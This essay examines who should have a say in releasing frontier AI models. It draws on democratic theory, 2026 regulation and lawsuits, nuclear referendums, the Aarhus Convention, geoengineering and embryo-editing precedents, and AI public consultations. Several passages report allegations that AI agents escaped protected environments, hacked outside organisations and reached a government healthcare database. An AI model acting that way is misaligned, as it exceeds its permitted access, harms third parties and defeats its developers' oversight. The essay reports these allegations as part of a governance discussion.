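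The principles also differ about which decisions people should have a say in. The all-subjected principle is about making laws, so it would give people a say in the licensing law but not in each application under it. An official who applied the law to one company would not be making law, just as the householder who locks the door is not. The all-affected principle applies to any decision with serious effects, so it could also support a say in the individual licence, though not necessarily a vote.

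All the principles give a say to most adult citizens living in the licensing country, unless we read the all-subjected principle narrowly. They agree most closely about domestic matters, such as how the country's own police may use the model, because the people affected by those rules and the people subject to them are mostly the same citizens. They disagree about foreign residents, who live under the law but may not share the national identity, and about emigrants, who may share the identity but no longer live under the law.

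The choice of principle matters most to people who have never lived in the licensing state. Under the all-affected principle, the Kenyan patients have a claim to some say in whether the company may sell its model. Under the rival principles, they usually have to rely on their own government to negotiate with that state.

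## Who decides today whether a frontier AI model is released, and who claims a say?

In late 2026, the developer decides whether to release a frontier model. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a licensing law like the one imagined above, so companies don't need official permission to release a model in either place. Governments can ask to test it first, and some can restrict it afterwards.

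### The company decides first

Leading developers decide whether to release their frontier models, and they write the safety policies that govern the decision. These policies typically list the dangerous abilities the developer will test for, such as help with building biological weapons, and the safeguards a model with those abilities needs before release. The developer also judges whether a model meets these requirements, and it can rewrite the policy.

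In November 2026, Anthropic used this freedom to pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

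Nobody outside Anthropic had a vote on these decisions, though they may well have been good ones. A hospital that feared the next model and a laboratory that was waiting for it could only learn about the pause afterwards. Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it judges the filters good enough.

Some outsiders influence Anthropic. Customers can buy a rival's model, and investors can sell their shares. Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of its board. The trustees hold no shares, but they pick their own successors. Amodei puts most emphasis on job candidates. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

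This influence is real, but it belongs to people the companies want something from, such as an engineer with three job offers. Patients at a Kenyan hospital have none. Competition also limits what one company can achieve by delaying a release. Amodei says that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic holds a model back for long, a rival may release something equivalent.

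Amodei wants legislation, and his outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the overall pace of development. Officials and evaluators would learn much more about what companies are doing, but the public would not get a vote. His approach also assumes that careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

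### What Washington can stop

American federal policy relies mainly on the companies' cooperation. President Donald Trump signed an order on AI oversight on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar order (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). After the June order, officials drew up a framework under which companies may submit an advanced model for government testing up to 30 days before release. They reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August, and classified the threshold that determines which models it covers (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*).

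The White House has kept the framework private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' concern that officials may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Without access to the rules, people lack even the weakest form of voice, which is the ability to comment on them usefully.

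In September, after companies' AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

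That displeasure may matter, because the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models in June even though Congress had passed no law on the release of frontier models. After that, a company may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary test.

The president, his advisers and the executives they meet have the most influence over this policy. American voters have some influence too, though people in other countries have no vote. In November, Americans returned control of Congress to the Democrats, which may lead to regulation (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Senate negotiators had already drafted a bill in September that would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

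### What the states and the European Commission can do

Some American states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025. But California leaves most of the framework's content to the company, so the state can more easily punish a developer for breaking its own rules than for setting weak ones.

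States can also sue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, arguing that ChatGPT was unsafe. Three months later, the state asked the court to bar the company from building new models without outside oversight. The judge has not ruled, but an OpenAI spokesperson said the company paused training of its most capable models after the filing and will not resume until it has more safeguards. If the filing contributed to that pause, one state's lawyers influenced a product that people use all over the world.

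The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the broadest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Developers must assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

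The first test of these powers may concern what companies do internally. After agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said formal investigations could begin within the month. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

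Europeans influence the Commission indirectly, through the governments that nominate its members and the elected Parliament that approves and can remove them. The Act also lets businesses that build on a general-purpose model complain about its developer. The Kenyan patients have none of these routes. A restriction on sales in Europe would help them only if the developer responded by making the model safer everywhere.

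### Seeking a say through the courts

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The groups asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on their allegations.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint challenges five practices. A company might carry out two of them entirely on its own premises: letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, and developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three involve deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack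 other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control.

Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. It cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. It also alleges that AI agents have already caused harm, for example by gaining access to an Australian government healthcare database.

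To bring a case like this under the Californian law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, so being affected by AI is not enough. The groups therefore say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. In a 2023 case brought by a medical association, California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can qualify in this way. A charity that reassigned its staff may therefore be able to sue, but an Australian patient whose records were in the database may not be able to unless the intrusion cost her money.

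The voters of one county elect San Francisco's Superior Court judges, but an order against all five companies would affect users on every continent. The range of application would be far wider than the domain of participants, as it was when one town could approve a nuclear plant.

Other people have asked the courts for the opposite. A suit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The decision affects both subscribers who want better models and campaigners who fear them. But the judge must decide whether the companies broke the law, not which group is larger or has more at stake. The courts therefore guarantee plaintiffs a hearing, and occasionally give them something close to a veto,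 but only on grounds that a legislature or earlier judges have already recognised.

### Whether affected people have a claim on the company

People affected by AI may have a moral claim to shape what AI companies do, whatever the law allows. *The Right to AI* defends such a claim and assesses participation with a ladder that the American planner Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969. The ladder runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein classed consultation as tokenism if the people consulted had no power over the result, which would include any consultation whose findings an AI company could ignore.

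Part of the paper's case is that the public produces the data on which companies train their models. This is a good reason for people to have a say in how companies collect and use data, and perhaps to share in the profits. It is a weaker reason for a say over release, because that claim has to rest on people's exposure to harms such as cyberattacks. Someone whose photographs helped to train a model is no more exposed to those than someone who has never been online.

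In *Globalizing Democracy and Human Rights* (2004), the political philosopher Carol Gould distinguishes insiders' claims from outsiders'. She argues that people engaged in a common activity have equal rights to take part in deciding its course. In a company, that includes at least the employees. She also argues that outsiders have a claim to significant input when a decision affects their basic human rights. On this view, an AI company's employees would share control of how it runs, and outsiders would have to be heard when a release could endanger their lives. Gould's argument doesn't settle who should have the final say if the employees vote to release a model and the outsiders object.

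In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the call for broad participation. He argues that such participation doesn't answer a genuine demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and takes so many resources that it creates injustices of its own. He also considers it morally short-sighted and a poor remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it. Because companies can sell AI anywhere, he writes that "the society that lives under AI is the global society," and he sees no obvious limit to who would have to take part.

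The objection about resources is persuasive for a company's internal choices. Developers constantly make decisions about data, test methods and software that most people have no time to follow. Those who did take part would probably be wealthier and less busy than the people they were meant to represent. The objection is much weaker against public involvement in decisions to release a frontier model, because there are only a few each year.

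Participation would duplicate existing institutions much less in the United States than in the EU. In the EU, a public body already supervises general-purpose models, while the American federal government tests the models that companies choose to submit, under rules that the public cannot see. Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and Trahan's demand for a civilian agency that people can see and question fits that proposal well. Himmelreich opposes giving everyone a part in AI development, but his view is compatible with strict public control over which models a company may release.

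A philosophical argument also supports letting companies exclude outsiders from research and the internal bodies that oversee it. The boundary problem is the question of who should have the same rights as existing members. An outsider might claim equal rights because the company's decisions affect her, because she is subject to its commands (the all-subjected principle), because she feels solidarity with its members, or because her involvement would improve its decisions. Employees take orders from the company and usually share some of its culture. Most outsiders can show only that its decisions affect them, and the company can benefit from their knowledge without treating them as equals. It may therefore consult them while reserving most authority for its staff.

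If this argument is right, supporters of wider participation who want outsiders to have only some say are asking for little that is new, since companies already invite members of the public to try unfinished products. Those who want outsiders to have an equal say need a much stronger justification than the fact that AI affects people.

The dilemma is incomplete, because outsiders could have much more say than a product trial gives them and still have much less than members of the company. For example, they could have a right to see test results, to appeal to an independent body, or to block one release without gaining any power over the next.

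The conclusion is still plausible for research and internal oversight. It resembles Miller's point that job candidates may have a great deal at stake but have no right to sit on the selection committee. The conclusion does not apply to release decisions. Solidarity may help employees run their own workplace, but it gives them no special authority to accept a danger on behalf of strangers, and if they own shares in the company, they have a financial reason to underestimate the danger.

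The same case for exclusion includes a proposal to give employees more power over their managers, because the staff who press for caution are often in a weak position. In a 2023 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Groves observed that many of the largest technology companies were calling for democratic AI while making mass redundancies in their responsible-AI teams. Workplace democracy might protect such staff, but a whole workforce could also prefer profit to safety, and its vote would give a dangerous release more legitimacy than it deserved. The case for exclusion therefore ultimately relies on a democratic state to control the company from outside.

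A company's internal choices can also affect outsiders. The complaint in San Francisco alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments within OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to discover it. The argument for leaving research to a company depends on the research itself having little effect on outsiders. The more harm a test can do outside the company, the more it resembles deployment, and the stronger the reasons for requiring public permission.

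### Who could authorise a company to decide for others

Companies also help write the public rules that apply to them. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal ask whether the companies' involvement could make those rules more democratic. They wrote while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Company executives have since signed an AI safety accord at the White House.

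Erman and Furendal distinguish "democratic agents" from "agents of democracy". People authorise a democratic agent to make policy on their behalf. They can do this directly, as EU citizens do when they elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, as when their governments appoint members of the Commission. An agent of democracy strengthens values such as transparency and accountability, whether or not anyone has authorised it to make decisions.

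Nobody has authorised AI companies in either way, so they represent only themselves when they help make rules. A company could pass on the public's concerns faithfully and still lack the authority to act on them. It could at most be an agent of democracy, and only if its commitment to democratic values was more than an attempt to win consumers' trust.

Companies' influence comes partly from their expertise, which Erman and Furendal call epistemic authority, and partly from their economic power, or market authority. Campaign groups more often have moral authority, which comes from pursuing aims that people generally admire. States have sometimes given such organisations formal powers. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor compliance with humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal think that organisations with moral authority,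 and possibly some with expertise, could acquire a similar role in AI, but see little prospect of companies doing so.

The argument works well for public rules. When six companies agree with the president on how to control AI, they may contribute knowledge and goodwill, but their agreement gives nobody else a say. The argument works less well for a company's own choices. Anthropic needs no public mandate to hire researchers or postpone training a model, and most businesses sell new products without claiming to represent anyone. To show that a company needs authorisation to release a frontier model, we have to add the premise that the release would impose serious risks on people who have not accepted them.

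Erman and Furendal's examples of authorisation also fall short of their own ideal. They hold that AI governance is democratic only if the people AI affects decide on its goals together, but the Commission gets its authority from Europeans alone. It therefore has a much better claim than any company to decide what developers may sell in Europe, but no authority to accept a risk on behalf of patients in Kenya.

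## What happened when the public was given a say over earlier technologies?

In 1978 Austrians could forbid a dangerous technology, at least on their own soil, which the Kenyan patients cannot do. They voted to forbid it by a margin of less than one percentage point.

### Two national votes on nuclear power

Austria's first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was ready to start when the country voted on it (Nuclear Monitor, *The AAI-Page*, 1998). The governing Social Democrats supported the plant. The opposition People's Party had withdrawn its support in 1977, and the Social Democrats' youth organisation proposed a referendum (Haus der Geschichte Österreich, *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*).

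Voters were asked to decide on a statute that would let the plant operate. On the evening of 5 November 1978, the interior minister announced 1,606,308 votes against and 1,576,839 in favour, or 50.47 percent to 49.53 percent. *The year 1978*, a history on the plant's website, gives these figures, and the final count differed only slightly. If about 15,000 people had switched sides, the plant would have opened.

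The vote was binding, so it defeated the statute. In December parliament banned nuclear power altogether. The owners kept the plant until March 1985, when they agreed to liquidate the company. *After the referendum* reports that the plant had by then cost 14 billion schillings, about €1 billion.

It is hard to know how many people were voting on nuclear power itself, because Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of the plant. He lost but stayed in office, and won the next election. Politicians went on debating whether to open Zwentendorf until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which probably did as much as the referendum to make Austria's ban on nuclear power last to this day.

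People in Czechoslovakia and Hungary, down the Danube from Zwentendorf, had no vote. The referendum result spared them the risk of an accident, but Austria built a coal-fired power station nearby instead, and its smoke and carbon dioxide also crossed borders.

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power on 23 March 1980, with three options on the ballot. Statistiska centralbyrån's *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980), the official report of the result, prints the options in full. The shares below are of valid ballots, and another 3.3 percent were blank.

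| Option | What it proposed | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Use at most the 12 reactors already running, finished or under construction, then phase them out as the need for electricity allowed | 904,968 | 18.9 percent |
| Line 2 | The same, plus energy saving, public ownership of nuclear plants and a local safety committee at each | 1,869,344 | 39.1 percent |
| Line 3 | Start no new reactors and close the six in service within ten years | 1,846,911 | 38.7 percent |

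Lines 1 and 2 had identical text on the front of the ballot paper, and Line 2's additions were on the back. There were two options, when one might have been enough, largely because the conservative Moderates would not campaign for public ownership.

No option won a majority, so the result needed interpreting. The CIA memorandum *Sweden* (1980) combined the votes for the first two options and concluded that Swedes had accepted an expansion from six reactors to as many as twelve, by 58 percent to 39. After the vote, the government lifted its moratorium on two completed reactors. But all three options would have ended nuclear power eventually, with none to keep it indefinitely, so it was equally true that almost 97 percent of voters had chosen a phase-out. Carens's point about Nozick's suitors, that someone else may already have decided which choices are available, also applies to whole electorates.

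The referendum was advisory, though the party leaders promised to respect it, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Sweden's vote for -- and against -- nuclear power* reported at the time. Parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. In 2010, with ten reactors still running, it voted instead to let owners replace old reactors with new ones. Since 2024 the law has set no limit on the number of reactors, and in 2025 parliament approved state support for building new ones. Six of the twelve reactors still operate. Sweden made all these changes without a second referendum.

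Critics could call this a broken promise, but nobody under 64 in 2026 was old enough to vote in 1980, and it isn't obvious why one generation's advice should bind the next. For just as long, Austria's ban has bound people who never voted on it.

Sweden let a wider range of residents vote than most countries did. Its electorate of 6.3 million included 221,553 foreign citizens who had lived in the country for several years, the kind of residents Britain left out in 2016. People in Copenhagen had no vote, though the Barsebäck reactors stood just across the strait. Line 3 would have closed those reactors by 1990, years before they shut down. In Malmöhus, the county that contained Barsebäck, only 24.9 percent chose Line 3, the lowest share in Sweden. Living near a reactor doesn't explain this by itself, because in Halland, which also had reactors, the figure was 42.8 percent. But the Malmöhus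 result does suggest that the Danes could not have relied on their nearest Swedish neighbours to vote as they would have.

### A right to comment on a neighbour's reactor

Austria's ban applied only within its borders, so Austrians who feared other countries' reactors needed another way to be heard, which two European treaties provide. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a state that plans a project likely to cause significant harm across a border must notify the countries at risk and let their people comment. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives rights directly to members of the public.

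The Aarhus treaty, published in Britain as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005), defines "the public concerned" as anyone who is affected by an environmental decision, is likely to be, or has an interest in it. The treaty forbids discrimination by citizenship, nationality or domicile. It probably comes as close to the all-affected principle as any international law in force.

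The rights themselves are more modest, since they give a foreigner a right to be heard but no vote or veto. The authorities must give the public concerned early and effective notice of a proposed project, and let them see the relevant documents and submit comments. The authorities must then take due account of those comments and give reasons for the decision.

A committee of legal experts reviews complaints about compliance with the Aarhus Convention, and its findings make these rights more specific. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects the most important findings. In a case about a Czech nuclear plant, the committee held that notifying people living within 13 kilometres wasn't enough, because everyone who might be concerned, including people abroad, should have a reasonable chance to find out. It also objected to a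 public hearing that ran from ten in the morning until three the next morning. In a Belarusian case, it required the notice of a cross-border hearing to appear in the foreign public's language. The authority must also remain free to refuse the project after hearing the comments.

Critics of the all-affected principle worried about who should list the people affected, and these findings bear on that problem. The committee expects the authorities to identify who might be concerned, and it praised a British law that also lets people register themselves. Misjudging someone's stake matters much less here than in a vote, because an extra comment doesn't outweigh anyone else's.

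Hinkley Point C, a pair of reactors under construction in Somerset, in the west of England, tested the right in practice. Umweltbundesamt's *Hinkley Point C*, an Austrian expert review, records that the British planning authority finished examining the project in September 2012. Vienna's environmental ombudsman, the Wiener Umweltanwaltschaft, wrote *KKW Hinkley Point C* (2013), a comment for the Espoo procedure, on 20 February 2013. The British government approved the project on 19 March. The Vienna office could therefore comment before the decision, but only after the examination had closed. The government had not consulted the public in Germany or in Ireland, which is far closer to the site than Vienna is.

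Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a Green member of the German parliament, complained to the Aarhus committee that summer. An environmental group in Ireland complained to the corresponding Espoo committee, which found in 2016 that Britain had not met its obligations, according to Phoblacht's *Britain's failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law* (2016). The Espoo committee later said that Britain should consider refraining from further work on the site (The Consultation Institute, *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point*), but work continued.

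The Aarhus committee adopted its own findings on 19 June 2017 (Oireachtas, 2017). It concluded that Britain had failed to ensure that the public concerned in Germany had a reasonable chance to learn about the project and take part. Construction was under way by then, and The Consultation Institute judged in *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention* that the ruling was very unlikely to affect it.

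BEIS, the British ministry responsible for energy, replied to Germany on 28 July 2017 in a letter, *Espoo Implementation Committee Recommendations* (2017). The ministry denied any breach of the Espoo Convention and pointed out that the member states, meeting in Minsk in June, had not endorsed the Espoo committee's recommendations. But it offered Germany 12 weeks to comment, and promised to publish a response and to consider how regulators might deal with any serious cross-border effects that came to light. It did not offer to reopen the decision, which was already more than four years old.

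In February 2019, nearly six years after the British government approved Hinkley Point C, the Espoo states adopted a decision on Britain's compliance over the plant. Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019) records that the decision needed a vote and passed by a three-quarters majority, and that the meeting described its decisions as binding on all parties.

Challenges to the plant's funding did no better. Austria went to court to overturn the European Commission's approval of British subsidies for the plant and lost, according to Enerdata's *EU court upholds state aid Hinkley Point C nuclear project UK*. Two environmental groups complained to the Aarhus committee that the public had no way to challenge the same approval, and in 2021 the committee found the EU in breach. It concluded that members of the public should have been able to go to court, but it did not rule on the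 subsidies.

Hinkley Point C is still unfinished. In November 2025 inspectors were checking the installation of its first control cabinets (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Hinkley Point C*, 2026). It was physically possible to stop the plant after the Germans had commented, since Austria had refused to start one that was already complete. Their comments were late because Britain regarded the question as closed.

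Britain consulted earlier on its next large plant, Sizewell C in Suffolk. It notified Ireland in July 2020, Ireland held a nationwide consultation, and Britain approved the plant two years later (Wicklow County Council, *Decision on the Development Consent Application for the Sizewell C*). The Hinkley dispute may well have prompted this change, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. If it did, the complaints helped people near the next plant more than the people who complained.

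The procedures are still in use. In May 2026 Finland notified its neighbours of a draft decree on nuclear facilities, and the Finnish Environment Institute (2026) asked them to reply by 2 July and to say whether they expected to be affected. Enforcement is less secure. The Aarhus committee is by design "non-confrontational, non-judicial and consultative", a phrase quoted by Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, who also describe efforts by Britain and the EU to weaken the system at a meeting in Geneva in November 2025. Before the meeting, Britain said it would refuse to endorse findings that it failed to consult the public routinely on draft environmental laws (Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*).

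The right to comment also requires a public decision to comment on. A reactor needs a permit, so there is an application for foreigners to read and an official who must answer them. A company that can release a frontier AI model without permission files no such application. Copying the Aarhus rules for AI would do little unless a government first required a licence to release a model.

### A balloon flight over northern Sweden

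SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, was a Harvard University project on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The researchers wanted to send a balloon about 20 kilometres up, release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust and measure how it behaved. They planned to test the balloon and its instruments first, without releasing anything, in June 2021 at the Swedish Space Corporation's launch site near Kiruna, in Sweden's far north.

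Harvard had appointed an independent advisory committee, whose members all worked in the United States. Nobody had consulted the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and north-west Russia, whose traditional lands include Kiruna. In February 2021 the Sámi Council, a federation of Sámi organisations from four countries, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee and asked it to cancel the flight. They complained that the project had reached an agreement with the space corporation without dialogue with the Sámi, the Swedish government or Swedish researchers. They also argued that a technology with consequences for the whole world should not advance without full global consensus.

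The Sámi Council had no legal power to stop the flight, but at the end of March the advisory committee recommended suspending it until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the researchers agreed. The flight never took place, and in March 2024 Harvard announced that it had ended the project. Of the project's two leaders, David Keith had by then moved to the University of Chicago, and Frank Keutsch no longer planned to carry out the experiment.

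The Sámi had a weak claim to a say in the test itself under most versions of the all-affected principle. A balloon that released nothing would have affected them about as much as any other research balloon from Kiruna. They objected to what the test might lead to. Arrhenius's version compares only the options being decided on, in this case a flight or no flight, so very little would be at stake. Goodin's version would include the Sámi, along with everyone else on earth, because it also counts the decisions that might come later.

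Goodin's reading fits the dispute better, but it doesn't explain why the Sámi in particular should have been able to halt the research. People in very hot countries might welcome a way to cool the planet, and they had no part in the decision either. The Sámi Council isn't an elected body (Sweden's Sámi have a separate parliament), and it wasn't trying to speak for India or Nigeria. Its influence came from the location of the launch site. If the researchers had stayed in the American south-west, where they first considered flying, the same letter would probably have had much less effect.

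The suspension had little effect on anyone less willing to consult. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released small amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without asking the authorities, and the Mexican government then announced a ban on such experiments. Another company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particles. The Harvard team had published its plans and set up a committee that could hear objections, which made it much easier to stop than a firm that had done neither. Voluntary consultation can therefore end up restraining mainly people who were already careful, though this isn't a reason to ignore objections.

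### Consensus on editing human embryos

The Sámi Council's demand for a worldwide consensus had a precedent in genetics. Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had settled the questions of safety and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

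This condition gave a wide range of people a say, but the organisers set out no procedure for meeting it. They did not specify whether "society" meant one country or the whole world, how many people had to agree, or who would judge whether they had. Any sizeable minority could block the technology indefinitely if the condition were read strictly, and almost anyone could claim to have met it if it were read loosely. In 2017 a committee of the American academies instead accepted that clinical trials might go ahead under strict conditions, with the public involved in continuing oversight but without a prior consensus.

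He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, went ahead without either. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had persuaded their parents to agree, though critics found the consent process badly flawed. The summit's condition had not stopped him, and a Chinese court punished him only after the girls were born, sentencing him in December 2019 to three years in prison under ordinary criminal law.

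The twins are a clearer example of affected future people than Tännsjö's nuclear waste. Editing changes an embryo that already exists, not who is born, so it is much more natural to say that He Jiankui affected the girl who grew from it. Neither she nor her descendants could have taken part in the decision.

In 2020 the political theorist John Dryzek and a large group of colleagues tried to supply the missing procedure. They proposed a global citizens' assembly on genome editing, in which about a hundred ordinary people from around the world, chosen by lot, would hear evidence and deliberate. The work began with national events. An Australian jury of about two dozen people met in Canberra in June 2021. A group of 21 people met near Cambridge in September 2022 to consider embryo editing in Britain, and a clear majority wanted the government to consider changing the law to allow it for serious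 genetic conditions. The global assembly does not appear to have met.

The British organisers chose only people with personal or family experience of genetic conditions. This is close to what the all-affected principle recommends, since these people have the most at stake in whether embryo editing becomes available. But it could also affect people who would never use it, for example by changing how others regard disability or putting parents under pressure to edit. A jury selected this way can report what many affected families want, but it can't show that society as a whole agrees. The government was free to ignore the result, and editing an embryo to start a pregnancy is still illegal in Britain.

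A third summit, in London in 2023, concluded that heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being. In 2025 three international scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium, while new American companies raised money to develop the technique, including Preventive, which had raised about $30 million. More than a decade after the first summit, there is still no consensus and no agreed way to reach one.

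### Comparing the cases

The people with the most power in these cases were also the most narrowly drawn group:

| Case | Binding force | Timing | People in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | Binding on parliament | After construction, before the plant started | No vote |
| Sweden, 1980 | Advisory | After six reactors had started | Foreign residents could vote, but people living abroad could not, except some Swedes |
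| Hinkley Point C | Duty to hear comments and consider them | For Germany, four years after approval | A right to comment |
| SCoPEx | None, but the researchers complied | Before the first flight | Sámi organisations from four countries objected |
| Genome editing | None | The call for consensus came before the first births, the juries after them | Included in principle, though the juries were national |

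No case combined a binding decision with a say for everyone affected abroad, because a parliament answers to its own voters at the next election and has little to gain by giving foreigners the last word. The Aarhus Convention could include foreigners on equal terms partly because the states that signed it gave up little power.

Legal force doesn't fully predict influence, however. The Sámi Council had no formal rights but got the flight suspended in about five weeks, while the Germans, who had a treaty on their side, took four years to win a finding and an invitation to comment. This is partly because Harvard could postpone a test flight cheaply, whereas Britain would have had to hold up a power station worth many billions of pounds. The advisory committee also had a reputation for independence to protect, which probably mattered.

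The Austrian case complicates the common advice to involve the public early. An earlier vote would have avoided wasting most of the cost of a power station, but this one still worked because it came before the step that created most of the danger. A vote on an AI model could also work after a company has trained the model but before it releases it, provided the model is safe to keep. Consulting very early has its own drawback. At the time of the 2015 genome-editing summit, there was no specific treatment to approve or reject, so people could only agree or disagree about a general idea.

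This evidence comes from a few well-known cases. People remember Zwentendorf and SCoPEx because the public stopped them. Consultations that changed nothing, or that led quietly to a sensible compromise, attract less attention, so we can't tell from these cases how often public involvement works. It doesn't always lead to refusal, since Swedish voters allowed six more reactors and the British jury leaned towards permitting embryo editing.

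We also can't use these cases to separate the effect of a public voice from everything else that was happening. Austria and Sweden voted within 17 months of each other, but the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania happened in between, Sweden already depended on reactors, and the two ballots asked different questions. It would be a mistake to attribute their different energy policies to one vote being binding and the other advisory. Whether either country chose well depends on how one weighs reactor accidents and waste against the harm from coal.

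The technologies were also easier to control than frontier AI. A reactor takes years to build and cannot be moved, and a geoengineering balloon needs a launch site. He Jiankui's work required a clinic, a laboratory and willing parents, yet he still edited embryos without his colleagues' approval. Someone who has a copy of an AI model's weights needs only enough computers to run it.

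## What have public consultations on AI decided, and what could a citizens' assembly decide?

No law requires AI developers to consult the public before releasing a model, but several have asked people for their views. Since 2022, they have heard from tens of thousands of people, mostly about how a chatbot should behave or what people want from AI. None of these consultations gave participants the power to stop a release.

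### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, wanted to see whether the public could write a model's constitution. They invited Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic reported the outcome in a post on its website, *Collective Constitutional AI*, and Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain the method in a paper of the same name.

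A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. They voted on statements about how the chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

To get into the constitution, a statement needed strong support from two groups of participants. Polis, the software that ran the vote, put people who tended to vote alike in the same group, and one group was nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other, and kept statements that scored at least 0.723. If both groups agreed equally, about 85 percent of each had to be in favour. A statement backed by 90 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one would score only 0.54 and fail, even though nearly 80 percent of all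 participants supported it.

The threshold for adopting a statement was far higher than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. This threshold protected the smaller group well, but it also removed the questions on which people disagreed most. One statement said that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another said roughly the opposite. Neither passed, so the public gave the model no instruction on which should come first.

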